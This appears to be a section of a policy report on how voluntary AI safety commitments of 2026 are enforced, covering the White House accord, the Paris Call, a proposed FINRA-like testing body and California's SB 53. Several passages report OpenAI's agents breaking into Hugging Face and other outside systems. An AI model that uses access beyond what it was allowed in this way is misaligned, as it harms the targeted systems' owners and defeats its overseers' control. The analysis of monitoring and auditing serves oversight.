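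Anthropic's report in October made it even harder to measure any spillover from the Hugging Face incident. After that, a customer or official who distrusted Anthropic might have been reacting to OpenAI's agents or to Anthropic's own. The clearest period to study is therefore the about eleven weeks between late July and 9 October, although other developers were dealing with their own incidents then too.

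## Arrangements that hand enforcement to auditors, boards or a standards body

In September 2026 six AI companies promised President Trump that each would hire an outside auditor to check its safety controls. An auditor is paid for the work and does not compete with the company, so the checking does not depend on a rival volunteering to do it. But an auditor can only report a failure, and the voluntary arrangements of 2026 mostly don't provide for anyone else to decide what follows.

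### The White House accord

The agreement signed on 29 September is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and other reporters call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

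Lists of the signers differ only in what they call Elon Musk's company. Musk founded it as xAI, and it is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. *Donald Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Agreement With Awkward Misspelling* (Martinez, 2026) calls it SpaceXAI. The other five signers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control:

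1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

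The first layer fills a gap in the older pledges. Signers promised to stop their models from breaking into other systems or using them "in unintended ways", including during training. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about two months before this promise, it was hard to name a joint commitment that the break-in violated. If it happened again, the other signers could point to this one.

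However, they would have no procedure for doing so. The text makes "every company" responsible for "its own technology" and sets no penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism either. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Signers could confront an offender at these meetings, an opportunity that the 2023 and 2024 pledges did not provide.

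Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Neither did Mistral or any Chinese company.

The accord contained no dates. In December, the companies agreed on some dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Carter (2026) had reported the task force's creation in October, in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what the White House published on 3 December.

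| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Make public a dated roadmap for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that the company is complying |

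A deadline makes a breach much easier to establish. A company without an auditor on 1 January will have broken its word, and it can't argue about definitions as Google could when its model card came late. But the roadmap is the only item on the list that a company has to announce, so outsiders may not learn whether it met the others. The board meeting is only an aim, and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

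### What happens when the auditor finds a fault

Suppose an auditor discovers that a company's monitoring misses some of its training runs. The auditor tells the board committee, which is supposed to make managers fix the problem. None of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government, the public or the other signers. The company's penalty is the cost of the repair. The other signers can't punish a breach they never hear about, and they won't learn of it at the regular meetings unless the company brings it up.

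The board committee could still make a difference inside a company. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord would give staff who raised such warnings, and the external auditor, a route to the directors, so executives would find it harder to keep bad news from them. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, got results at Philadelphia Electric by going past the managers to the directors, but only after the regulator had shut the plant.

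A committee's power also depends on who controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who resist him.

In the third layer, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. The December list does not change this, because the minimum standards due in January are internal and each company can write its own. Auditors who checked procedures in the chemical industry had no detectable effect on members' emissions or accidents, and an audit against a company's own standards could easily have the same result.

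### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

The accord does not define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also fails to explain what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing. Another might agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and customers might then mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai suggests a remedy that includes minimum qualifications and independent review of auditors' work. This suggestion deserves less weight because Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from strict rules about who may do them, but the gaps are evident in the accord's text.

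Commercial pressure can discourage an auditor from reporting honestly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm makes $2 million a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If an unwelcome report would end the contract, honesty would cost the firm $10 million. Suppose also that if the firm softens the report, there is a 5% chance that outsiders find out and stop hiring it. The firm then has a financial reason to be honest only if exposure would cost it more than $200 million, because 5% of $200 million is $10 million. If the developer had to publish the report, and this raised the chance of exposure to 50%, that threshold would fall to $20 million. Secrecy therefore weakens the auditor's incentive to be honest, and it also prevents other developers from learning what the audit found.

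A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors misreport when the companies they audit choose and pay them, and that changing who pays can reduce this. Factories there had to submit environmental audits from firms they hired themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. But a regulator could punish these factories, so the experiment does not show that honest audits would be enough without one.

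Another difficulty is that people who know how to attack a model may know little about examining a company's internal controls, and the reverse is true of accountants. Desai describes one attempt to combine these skills, in which an American accountants' body and the firm AIUC join an established examination of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the Washington agreement within six weeks. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Google and Meta signed only the Washington agreement. The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

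Signers of the Call promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The alerts are more relevant to peer enforcement, because other signers would learn of failures that the White House accord lets a company disclose only to its auditor and board. But the Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A company that warned the others two months after an incident could still claim it had kept its promise, and one that skipped outside testing could say that testing was not appropriate. Signers of the Seoul commitments already have the same loophole.

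As reported, the Call does not specify who would settle such a dispute or what penalty a company that lost would face. The six governments that signed it could settle both questions in their own laws, but they have not promised to.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published an essay with a more ambitious proposal. He called for a US-led body, similar to the brokers' regulator FINRA, that would set standards for frontier models and test them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relays a CNN report from September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. The talks had begun in response to Hassabis's essay, before that month's wider argument about slowing AI development.

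Such a body could detect breaches that rivals cannot see, because its staff would examine the model itself. The accounts of the talks do not specify what would happen after it found one.

An AI oversight body could be funded by the firms it oversees, as FINRA is. It could still avoid the worst of the conflict of interest that auditors face if every developer paid a fixed fee and the body decided whom to test and how thoroughly. Inspections like those at nuclear plants would cost many times the Frontier Model Forum's budget. A body with three founders would also depend heavily on each of them, and a founder that threatened to stop paying might get gentler treatment.

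Federal law requires brokers to join FINRA, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI cannot create such a requirement by agreement. Unless Congress required membership, a developer that expected to fail an assessment could decline to join, or leave after a bad result, just as Roche stayed away from the British drug industry's association.

If a developer's model failed a test, a voluntary body could tell the developer privately, publish the result or withdraw a certificate. It could not lawfully stop the release, and if its founders agreed to cut off a competitor that had failed, they would risk a lawsuit over a group boycott. Rubio-Licht argues that a company that fails should have to fix its model or keep it off the market, because otherwise the tests are only symbolic. That would require legislation, or contracts in which members accept the body's decisions in advance. Miranda Bogen of the Center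 for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Bogen said the missing pieces included a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks and a duty to correct the failures.

Other proposals from the same weeks would instead place inspectors inside the companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted outside teams with "employee-like access" to verify that companies keep their safety commitments. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, considers the bill real progress but argues that oversight will begin too late unless companies keep records as they go and the verification is truly independent. An evaluator who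 works alongside the engineers would notice a skipped test when it happened, but might also come to depend on their goodwill.

Musk suggested that rivals test each other's models before release, with three or four leading Chinese companies taking part. OpenAI and Anthropic had tried something similar in 2025, when each published its findings about the other's models. Peer testing would give companies direct knowledge of a breach, which they have mostly lacked. It would also bring back the suspicion that surrounds any accusation by a competitor, and a company might hesitate to fail a rival that would soon be testing the company's own next model.

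### The argument over self-policing

Supporters of these arrangements point out that AI changes faster than legislators act. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier report from the House's AI task force. The six companies agreed on dates about nine weeks after signing the accord. Hassabis argued that testing has to be adaptable because the models improve quickly. Trump said that the models are complex and hard for outsiders to get into, which is an argument for leaving inspection to people with technical knowledge.

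The administration considers this better than regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thought it left questions unanswered.

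Two of the signers, Amodei and Zuckerberg, described the text as a start, and it leaves room for its measures to become law. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The speed of AI development is a good reason to let experts write and revise the tests, but a much weaker one for leaving out consequences for failing them. A rule that a company must publish a failed result, or repair the fault before release, does not go out of date when the next model appears. FINRA's rules show that a private body can keep its standards current while the law makes its decisions enforceable.

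### When the law enforces a company's own promise

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under the law, large frontier developers must write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. A company that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and a court decides the case.

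Enforcement by the attorney general removes most of the reasons coalition members have for not punishing each other. The attorney general does not sell AI models, does not need a member to volunteer as enforcer, and loses nothing if the offender resigns from the Forum. A developer can't escape the law by leaving a coalition. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and it requires companies to report the most serious safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days.

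| Arrangement | Who detects a breach | Who decides | Who learns of it | What the offender loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal team and external auditor | The company's board committee | The board; nobody outside need know | No stated penalty |
| Paris Call | Outside testers, where a company uses them | Nobody named | Other signers, through alerts about serious incidents | No stated penalty |
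| Proposed standards body | The body's testers | Presumably the body | Undecided | Undecided |
| SB 53 | The company's own reports, employees and state officials | A court, if the attorney general sues | The public, once there is a lawsuit | Up to $1 million per violation |

If SB 53 had been in force, Google probably could not have excused its three-week delay in publishing a model card by calling the release a preview. The law now requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and it counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it.

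The $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size. It is less than a millionth of the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking money in September. A court's finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt more than the fine. It could also help peers, since a coalition could act without first having to settle whether a breach took place.

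The law still lets a company loosen its framework, though the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Making promises enforceable also gives lawyers a reason to write vaguer ones. A company can be sued for canceling a yearly outside audit of its controls that its framework promises, but it runs much less risk if the framework promises only outside review "as appropriate." The White House accord gains legal force in California only to the extent that signers copy it into their frameworks in definite terms.

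Federal consumer law offers a weaker version of the same thing. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, and has long done so over broken privacy promises. It could in principle treat a false claim about a safety audit the same way. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the December deadlines. But Duball noticed that when Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the commission.

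Private plaintiffs cannot collect SB 53's penalties, so they need another law to sue under. Plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face break-in allege that OpenAI violated California's law against unauthorised computer access, and they cite SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Congress could also override SB 53. It has tried to override state rules on AI, without success so far, and Trump continues to oppose a federal statute that might replace them.
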